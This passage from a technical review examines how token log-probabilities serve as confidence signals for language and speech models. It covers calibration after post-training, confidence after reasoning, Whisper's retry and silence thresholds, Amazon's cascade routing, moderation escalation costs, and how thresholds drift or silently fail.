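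For base models, which have had no training after pretraining, this confidence was nearly always well calibrated. When about 70% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was right about 70% of the time. Calibration was similar whether the prompt asked for a word or a full sentence, although a full sentence can be worded in far more ways. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

This doesn't measure how much worse a log-probability threshold performs when probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Pishehvar and colleagues came closer by comparing grouped answers with the mean log-probability, but drawing ten answers also shows whether separate attempts at a problem reach the same result, which probably matters more in arithmetic than wording does. Computing the entropy of the same samples with and without grouping would isolate the effect of wording. For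 a system that can't spare the compute for extra samples, the easiest precaution is to ask for answers in a fixed, short form.

### Tokens that carry the answer

Even when an answer has only one wording, most of its tokens have little to do with whether it is right. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", in which only "Mars" answers the question.

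Suppose each word is one token. In one case, the model gives "Mars" a probability of 0.3 and the other six words 0.98 each. In another, it gives "known" 0.3, perhaps because "called" would also fit, and the other six words, including "Mars", 0.98 each. Both cases have a geometric mean of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.3, so neither score can distinguish uncertainty about the planet from uncertainty about the wording.

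MARS gives more weight to the tokens that matter. It replaces the equal weight of 1/L that each token has in the mean, where L is the number of tokens, with

w = 1/(2L) + u/2

where u is the token's importance, and the importances add up to 1. To find them, the method removes one phrase at a time and asks a small model, trained to mark answers, whether the shortened answer still matches the full one. The more a removal damages the answer, the more important the phrase. It works with phrases because the tokens of a name such as "William Shakespeare" belong together, and it divides a phrase's importance equally among its tokens.

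If all the importance falls on "Mars", the score is 0.50 when the model is uncertain about the planet and 0.90 when it is uncertain about the verb. Importance is usually this lopsided because the method exaggerates small differences. If removing one phrase does 0.05 more damage than removing another, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first phrase gets about 150 times the importance of the second.

Testing every phrase separately would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a model with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and their importances in one pass. They report that the weighting improved existing uncertainty methods on three question-answering datasets with five language models. It still requires an extra model call, though one that takes little compute.

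Weighting tokens by meaning doesn't help when a name is correct but rare. If the model gives an obscure composer's name a probability of 0.3 because the name was rare in its training data, the minimum token probability will be low, and MARS will lower the score further because the name is the important part of the answer. MARS can identify the token the answer depends on, but it can't determine whether that token's low probability reflects an error or only a rare name.

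Another option is to score only the answer. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) has the model write a short trial answer and scores it by its lowest token probability, excluding the surrounding formatting. The minimum suits numbers because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. In a full sentence, the lowest probability would often reflect a harmless choice of words.

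### Early tokens or the whole response

If only some tokens matter, their position might show which ones. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a response that best predicts its quality. For each school essay and each marking criterion, GPT-4o-mini played an "Advocate", who described the essay's strengths, and a "Skeptic", who replied with its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then rated every argument from 1 to 3 on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence. It also flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

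Keramati and colleagues then computed the mean, median, minimum, maximum, range and slope of the token log-probabilities in different parts of each argument, such as the first three tokens or the final half. The table shows which of these statistics had the highest rank correlation with the total rating.

| Essays | Role | Best predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | Advocate | Median of the whole response | 0.379 |
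| Set 7 | Skeptic | Range of the first three tokens | 0.208 |
| Set 8 | Advocate | Range of the first three tokens | 0.320 |
| Set 8 | Skeptic | Range of the first three tokens | 0.196 |

Early tokens were the strongest predictor in three of the four rows, although the paper's abstract describes them as consistently the strongest. The highest correlation came from the whole response, where even the ordinary mean reached 0.353. Early tokens did better at detecting critical failures, with an AUROC of 0.849 for the Advocate on set 7 and 0.759 on set 8. The Skeptic's AUROCs were about 0.63.

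Keramati and colleagues explain the early signal by noting that confidence varied most between responses in the first few tokens and was similar across responses in the middle sections. On average, it started high, dropped sharply and then levelled off. However, the range of three log-probabilities may mainly reflect which stock phrase the model opened with, and that could be related to quality for reasons other than the model's uncertainty.

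The correlations are also likely to be somewhat too high, because each is the best of many candidates tested on the same data. The ratings varied little, with 93.1% of arguments getting full marks for evidence, and they measure the quality of arguments about essays rather than the correctness of answers. The study gives a reason to test early tokens as a separate input to a learned rule, but not to replace the mean with them.

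### What post-training does to the score

Companies usually train a base model further before deploying it, so that it follows instructions and produces responses people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises evidence that this post-training damages calibration even when it improves accuracy. One reason is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. The chat format also contributes, because tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

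Nakkiran and colleagues have a theory of why pretraining gives good calibration. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative log-probability of the true text. Suppose a model puts 70% on its most likely answer to a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer, so training should remove the error. The model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts generating text, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

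Methods that reward preferred responses have no such penalty, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations with the ordinary pretraining loss were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, was much less well calibrated.

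If post-training only worsens calibration, a new threshold can compensate. But post-training can also change how answers rank by confidence, which adjusting the threshold cannot undo. For example, suppose it sharpens every distribution as a temperature of 0.5 would. One question has two possible answers at 0.5 each, and another has one answer at 0.45 and eleven at 0.05 each. Before sharpening, the model is more confident on the first question. Afterwards, its confidence is still 0.5 on the first but has risen to 0.88 on the second.

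*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured token entropy, and its results suggest that token-level scores keep some of their ranking ability after post-training. In one family of models, average entropy was 1.175 nats for the base version, 1.055 after fine-tuning on examples and 0.776 after DPO, a total drop of about a third.

Tuning did more harm to the variety of sampled answers. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by wording, and on 79% when Liu grouped them by embeddings. In a direct comparison, this happened on 28.5% of questions with the tuned version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% with its base version. The effect depends on the training recipe, and Tulu-3, another tuned model, showed it on only 0.5% of questions.

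When all ten answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so it can't rank those questions. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on them, slightly better than chance. A model that has learned a popular misconception can still assign it high probability. On TruthfulQA as a whole, token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.52, and in half of the 24 subject categories, token entropy was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

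On the GSM8K mathematics problems, token entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping the half of answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, which implies that about 75.6% of the other half were correct. The experiment didn't test whether a larger model would have done better on that other half.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared token probabilities with the confidence that models expressed in their wording. Averaged over five models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better on every dataset.

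### Near-certain answers after reasoning

A model that reasons in writing has usually stated its conclusion before it gives the final answer. Writing the answer is then mostly copying, so the answer's tokens are highly probable even if the reasoning contains a mistake. *TERMINATOR* (2026) aligned many reasoning traces at the point where the final answer first appears and found that token confidence consistently spiked there.

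The probability of an answer a to a question depends on all the reasoning traces r that the model might write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

The log-probability of the answer tokens measures only P(a | r), the probability of the answer a given the one reasoning trace r that the model wrote. Suppose half of the possible traces lead to 12 and half to 15, and each trace makes its own conclusion 99% certain. The answer tokens then have a probability of 0.99 in either case, although the model is equally likely to answer 12 or 15. Sampling several traces would reveal the disagreement.

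*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. It compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for the mean log-probability of the answer tokens and for agreement among ten sampled answers.

| Test | Mean: direct | Mean: prompted | Mean: trained | Agreement: direct | Agreement: prompted | Agreement: trained |
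|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Without reasoning, the mean was better than agreement on all four tests and needed only one answer, but with reasoning it was worse on all four. On MathVista, the trained model's mean was slightly worse than a random ranking.

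To check the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the predicted answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The mean's ratio rose from 0.075 to 0.436, close to the 0.469 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.146, so most of the loss came from the answer's presence in the text. The evidence from MathVista is less clear because masking random tokens there made the ranking much worse, probably by breaking up the calculation.

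Long reasoning was not to blame. Longer traces went with lower confidence, presumably because the questions were harder.

The effect varies between models. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested whether entropy could detect false claims about what an image contains. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning lowered the AUROC of answer entropy from 0.899 to 0.492. For GLM, a reasoning model from another family, answer entropy after reasoning still had an AUROC of 0.716. The entropy of the reasoning text did better for both models (0.647 for Qwen and 0.759 for GLM), so a system that can read the log-probabilities of the whole trace can use that instead. For Qwen, however, this recovers less than half of the lost AUROC.

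The evidence on text-only models is more mixed. In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), the entropy of the answer tokens ranked answers well in one test and was close to chance in another. Min and colleagues counted many confident wrong exits in early-stopping experiments, which is what this mechanism would produce.

Agreement between samples can also be miscalibrated after reasoning. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through GSM8K problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak majority, so confidence was too low. This fits their theory, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its answer before it begins.

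A system can improve even as its confidence score gets worse. On MathVista, training the model to reason eliminated the mean's ability to rank answers but raised accuracy from 63.6% to 80.3%. Welch and colleagues also found that, with the mean as the score, the share of answers that were both accepted and wrong fell from 14.8% to 10.8%, averaged over all acceptance rates. A team that chose between the two models by the quality of their confidence scores would have picked the one with more accepted errors.

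## Deployed systems and production data

### Whisper's retry rule

Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, contains one of the most widely used mean log-probability rules. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), developers still download Whisper's large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows. An encoder processes the sound, and a decoder, a language model conditioned on that sound, writes the transcript one token at a time. Each segment of the transcript therefore has a mean log-probability, just as a chat model's answer does.

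*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes when the system retries a segment. Whisper first decodes the segment at temperature 0. If the mean token log-probability is below −1.0, or the text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4, it tries again at temperature 0.2. It keeps raising the temperature in steps of 0.2 until a result passes both tests or the temperature reaches 1.0. Whisper can make up to six attempts this way, all with the same model, so retries add randomness but never escalate to a stronger model.

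A mean of −1.0 is a geometric mean token probability of 0.37, which is a lenient threshold. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the reference page for its hosted version of Whisper, a plain sentence about a beach has a mean of −0.29, or a probability of 0.75. A 60-token segment with ten tokens at probability 0.01 and 50 at 0.95 would still pass, with a mean of −0.81. The rule detects decoding that has broken down, but a few wrong words won't trigger it.

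Some failures raise the mean log-probability. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and each repetition makes the next one more predictable. Suppose it writes an eight-token phrase with each token at probability 0.5, then repeats it 20 times with each token at 0.99. The phrase alone has a mean of −0.69, but the whole loop has a mean of −0.04. Any threshold on the mean that rejects this loop would also reject the sentence about the beach.

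The compression check finds loops from the text alone. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula, which divides the length of the text by its length after compression with zlib. Zlib is a standard tool that replaces repeated sequences with short references. A 50-character sentence repeated ten times compresses to little more than the length of one copy, so the ratio is about 8.

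Whisper's developers consider loops, in which the model repeats text, the most common failure. In a comment quoted in the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters*, they add that the last retry is less likely to loop, but also less likely to produce a correct transcript. When the GDELT Project, which monitors news media, switched retries off, repeated text replaced more than half of a broadcast.

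In the Whisper paper's own tests, adding retries didn't change the word error rate on any of seven collections of long recordings, and the average stayed at 10.6%. The developers had already added beam search, which considers several candidate transcripts at once and makes loops less frequent, so the retries may have had little left to fix. Looping also depends on the model. Zolkepli tested several versions without retries on clips that repeat a sound an exact number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, the smaller "turbo" version wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained, while large-v3 showed no such excess at the 95th percentile.

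### Invented text and lost speech

Recordings also contain pauses, music and noise, which should produce no text. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, but its developers found this estimate unreliable by itself, so they combined it with the mean log-probability. According to the parameter reference on Mintlify, Whisper treats a segment as silent only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the mean log-probability is below −1.0. In the Whisper paper, adding this rule lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%.

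Because the rule requires both conditions, text with a high enough mean log-probability is kept however high the no-speech probability is. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested the default thresholds on 26,963 clips of street noise and other sounds. The small version of Whisper passed 72.6% of the clips as speech, and large-v3 passed 86.9%. Some clips did contain voices, but removing everything labelled as speech, music or human sound from one of the datasets lowered its rates by less than two points. The paper reports that invented text often had a high mean and a low no-speech probability, so neither condition caught it.

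Much of this text consists of stock phrases. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper on ten clips without speech, and Whisper produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Such phrases are probably common enough in internet audio that a model trained on it assigns them high probability. The compression check doesn't help much because most invented text doesn't loop. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper invented text in 40.3% of 301,317 runs, and only 9.1% of those cases involved a loop.

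The published rates vary widely partly because researchers count different things. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 room-tone clips, but wrote something, even if only a full stop, for all of them.

Whisper's signals also do badly on recordings of real speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 transcribed segments of company earnings calls, of which people had marked 23.8% as containing invented text. A logistic regression on the mean log-probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability got an F1 score of 23.6%. F1 combines the share of flagged segments that are bad with the share of bad segments that get flagged. Flagging every segment would score about 38%. The low score may partly reflect a cautious cut-off, since F1 depends on the cut-off as well as on how well the classifier ranks segments. A classifier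 that used the decoder's internal states reached 62% to 66%, so the model contained better information about these errors than the three standard signals provided.

The thresholds can also discard good text. The developer zh-plus reported that Whisper large-v2 often dropped Chinese and Japanese segments that it had transcribed correctly, and suggested disabling all three thresholds and using a separate speech detector. This is one user's experience, but a threshold of −1.0 could plausibly be too strict for languages in which Whisper assigns lower probabilities to its tokens.

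Separate detectors also make mistakes. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that the common detector Silero removed so much whispered speech that the word error rate on whispered clips was 41.1% even at a lenient setting, compared with about 10% for another detector, TEN. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) instead edited the decoder's internal states to raise the no-speech probability on doubtful clips. This cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 31.3% to 3.7% on average, but Whisper then rejected 0.4% to 10% of clips with real speech, depending on the model and test set.

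### Product attributes at Amazon

In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (2026), Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues at Amazon studied a more typical cascade, in which one language model escalates to another. The task was to fill in attributes such as weight or colour from a product's title, description and specifications. The model could give a value or abstain, and abstaining was correct when the attribute didn't apply or the text didn't reveal its value.

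The small model was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fine-tuned on about 9 million examples, and the large one was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without that fine-tuning. The test set had about 408,000 human-labeled examples. Mansoori and colleagues removed fixed formatting tokens before computing the mean log-probability, because those tokens would have diluted it.

The mean token log-probability detected errors slightly better when the small model gave a value (AUROC 0.743) than when it abstained (0.715). Scores for correct and incorrect abstentions overlapped heavily near the top of the scale, with about 75% of correct abstentions and 47% of incorrect ones having a mean between −0.1 and 0. A threshold low enough to avoid flagging most correct abstentions would therefore miss many incorrect ones.

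The signal also worked better for some kinds of value than for others. The AUROC was 0.86 for numbers, 0.78 for yes/no attributes, 0.74 for choices from a list and 0.72 for free text. Typical scores also differed, so a single threshold of −0.05 would escalate 14.5% of yes/no values and 48.3% of free-text values, although the two groups had similar error rates (19.0% and 21.5%).

Mansoori and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that depends on the type of output:

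- If the small model abstains, keep its answer.
- If it gives a value, escalate when the mean is at or below the threshold for that kind of attribute.

They set the threshold for each kind of value so that about 20% of those values in a separate set of examples would be escalated. The thresholds ranged from −0.022 for yes/no attributes to −0.145 for free text. In the results below, precision is the share of a model's values (or abstentions) that were right, and recall is the share of the true ones that it found. Costs are relative to the small model's.

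| Policy | Value precision | Value recall | Abstention precision | Abstention recall | Escalated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 79.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Large model only | 75.5% | 67.7% | 38.8% | 57.6% | 100% | 19.8 |
| One threshold for all outputs | 81.2% | 84.8% | 59.8% | 47.5% | 28.4% | 6.3 |
| One threshold for values, keep abstentions | 81.7% | 84.7% | 60.1% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 6.0 |
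| Threshold per kind of value, keep abstentions | 81.5% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 46.9% | 19.3% | 4.6 |

Compared with one threshold for all values, the type-specific rule escalated about a quarter fewer cases with nearly the same precision. Simply escalating less would achieve part of this result. Applying the single-threshold rule to a random 73% of cases would also escalate 19.3%, with a value precision of about 81.0% and a recall of about 86.1%. The type-specific rule's precision is roughly half a point higher. A stricter single threshold would probably close some of that gap, because it would escalate the most doubtful values first.

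The large model's low accuracy when it abstains is as good a reason as the weaker log-probability signal to keep the small model's abstentions instead of escalating them. Only 38.8% of the large model's abstentions were right, while the small model was right on about 66% of even its least confident abstentions, those with a mean log-probability below −0.2. The first model's low confidence doesn't justify escalation by itself, as Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule implies.

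The type-specific rule raised value precision by 2.3 points over the small model alone, but it lowered value recall by 4 points and cost 4.6 times as much. Using the cascade makes sense for Amazon if a wrong value on a product page, such as an incorrect weight, does much more harm than a missing one. The published costs also appear to leave out running the small model on escalated cases, which would raise the ratio from 4.6 to about 4.8.

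### Sending doubtful moderation cases to people

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied content moderation, where the system escalates to a human reviewer. The model answered with a single digit: 0 if the content didn't break a policy, 1 if it did, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the policy didn't cover the case. A one-digit answer avoids the problems of length and wording that affect scores on longer text.

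The method combines several signals:

- the probability of the most likely token, the gap between the top two, and the entropy of the top five
- the confidence that the model states in its answer
- whether it answered 2 or 3

A ridge regression, a simple linear model, used these to estimate the chance that the language model was right. The system escalated when the estimate was below a threshold. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the language model reason before it answered, but this inflated its confidence, so they left those results out.

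The tests covered 1,680 English texts, using seven models, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, using nine. On the texts, combining the signals raised the AUROC for detecting GPT-4o mini's errors from 0.836 with the best single signal to 0.935, and cut escalations from 331 to 148 out of about 900 cases. For GPT-4o, the AUROC barely changed (0.905 to 0.906), yet escalations fell from 275 to 151, so most of that drop must come from where the system set its escalation threshold. Results on the videos were mixed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the combined score had a lower AUROC than a single signal (0.683 against 0.752). Each video test contained only 45 errors, so these differences are uncertain.

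For most models on the text data, token probabilities were still the most useful group of signals, since removing them raised the cost more than removing any other group.

Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the customers the business would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. On the texts, they report that the total cost for GPT-4o mini fell from $127 with no escalation to $38 with the combined score. Escalating based on a threshold on a single signal cost $132 to $138, more than never escalating.

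The $38 figure is too low because the formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. If a missed error costs 1, a caught one costs 0.64 for the review, so catching it saves 0.36. The formula gives a caught error a cost of 0.64 − 1, or −0.36, which makes the saving look like 1.36. The $38 is also less than the reviews alone would cost. Since 135 errors cost $127, a review costs about $0.60, and 148 reviews would cost about $89.

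The published scores imply that the combined method caught roughly 95 to 100 of the 135 errors. Counting every missed error and every review once gives a total of $122 to $127, so escalation saved at most about 4%.

Under Chow's rule, a review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile only if the model has less than a 36% chance of being right, and few cases are that doubtful. If a review cost 10% as much as an error, the same decisions would cut the total cost by about 60%. A moderation team should therefore work out the ratio of review cost to error cost before working on better confidence signals.

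### Which providers return log-probabilities

Teams that run an open-weight model on their own servers can read the token probabilities directly, but those using a hosted model depend on the provider for them, and access has become less reliable with newer models.

OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for request options differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum thread from March 2026, a developer quotes the error message expected for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer says their team had used log-probabilities from GPT-4o mini to score answers and had to stop after moving to GPT-5 mini.

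Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Access has since been inconsistent. A developer in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked one day and returned an error the next. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Google's newer Interactions programming interface also lacks the settings that the older one uses to request log-probabilities, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

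Anthropic's Claude 3.7 did not expose log-probabilities at all.

These limits matter less for a cascade, because only the model that answers first needs to provide a score, so a team can run a small open-weight model itself and escalate to any hosted model. They matter more for stopping a hosted reasoning model early, which requires access to its token probabilities while it is generating.

Even when a provider returns log-probabilities, a team needs to know whether the provider calculated them before or after applying temperature, because a threshold tuned on one kind doesn't suit the other. The team can check by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities for the same first token. If they differ by much more than they do between identical requests, the provider is applying temperature first.

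### How a threshold drifts or fails

Log-probabilities for the same input vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together, which changes the rounding errors. A case very close to the threshold can therefore pass one time and escalate the next. Changing the numerical precision, for example by compressing the model's weights to save memory, can shift the scores more consistently.

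Changes to the model are a bigger risk because they can move all the scores in one direction. In Amazon's data, raising a common threshold from −0.05 to −0.03 would increase the share of free-text values escalated from 48.3% to 57.5%. An update that lowered every mean log-probability by 0.02 would have the same effect at the original threshold, even if the model remained just as accurate.

Providers usually offer fixed model versions, but customers rarely check that these stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes monitoring them through log-probabilities. These vary randomly between identical requests, but simple statistics on them could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. This test can't show whether a threshold for stopping or escalating still works, since a tiny change may not affect any decisions, but a team can rerun its labelled cases when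 the test detects a change.

The software around a model can also change how a rule works, even when the thresholds stay the same. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* saved computation in Whisper by skipping retries whenever the no-speech probability was high, since that probability doesn't depend on sampling. This also stopped retries for segments that had failed only the compression check. A later step discarded silent segments only if their mean log-probability was low, so repetitive text with a high mean was not retried and stayed in the transcript. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected this by treating a segment as silent only if it had also failed the log-probability check.

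Moving a model to different software can remove the log-probability rule. Zolkepli notes that vLLM offers none of Whisper's three thresholds, so a company that switches to vLLM for speed loses the retries and the silence filter unless it rebuilds them.

Attackers are another concern, since Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, found that specially crafted inputs can mislead cascades.

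A missing field can disable a threshold without any visible failure. tianpan.co's *The Logprobs Field Your Provider Removed That Broke Your Confidence Router Silently* describes a system that treated missing log-probabilities as high confidence. Its engineers had added this default during an outage to avoid sending everything to the expensive model. When the provider later removed the field from their service tier, the system accepted every answer for six weeks. Costs fell, so the change looked like a success until a customer complained. The post names no company and may not describe a real event, but the mistake is easy to make. A program that sums an empty list of log-probabilities gets 0, which is also the log-probability of complete certainty, and so accepts the answer.

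Gemini's error message was safer than the empty list a developer reported from GPT-5.1, because a failed request is hard to overlook. A program should treat a missing score as a separate case and raise an alert. It should also track the escalation rate. In the blog post's account, that rate would have dropped to zero on the first day.
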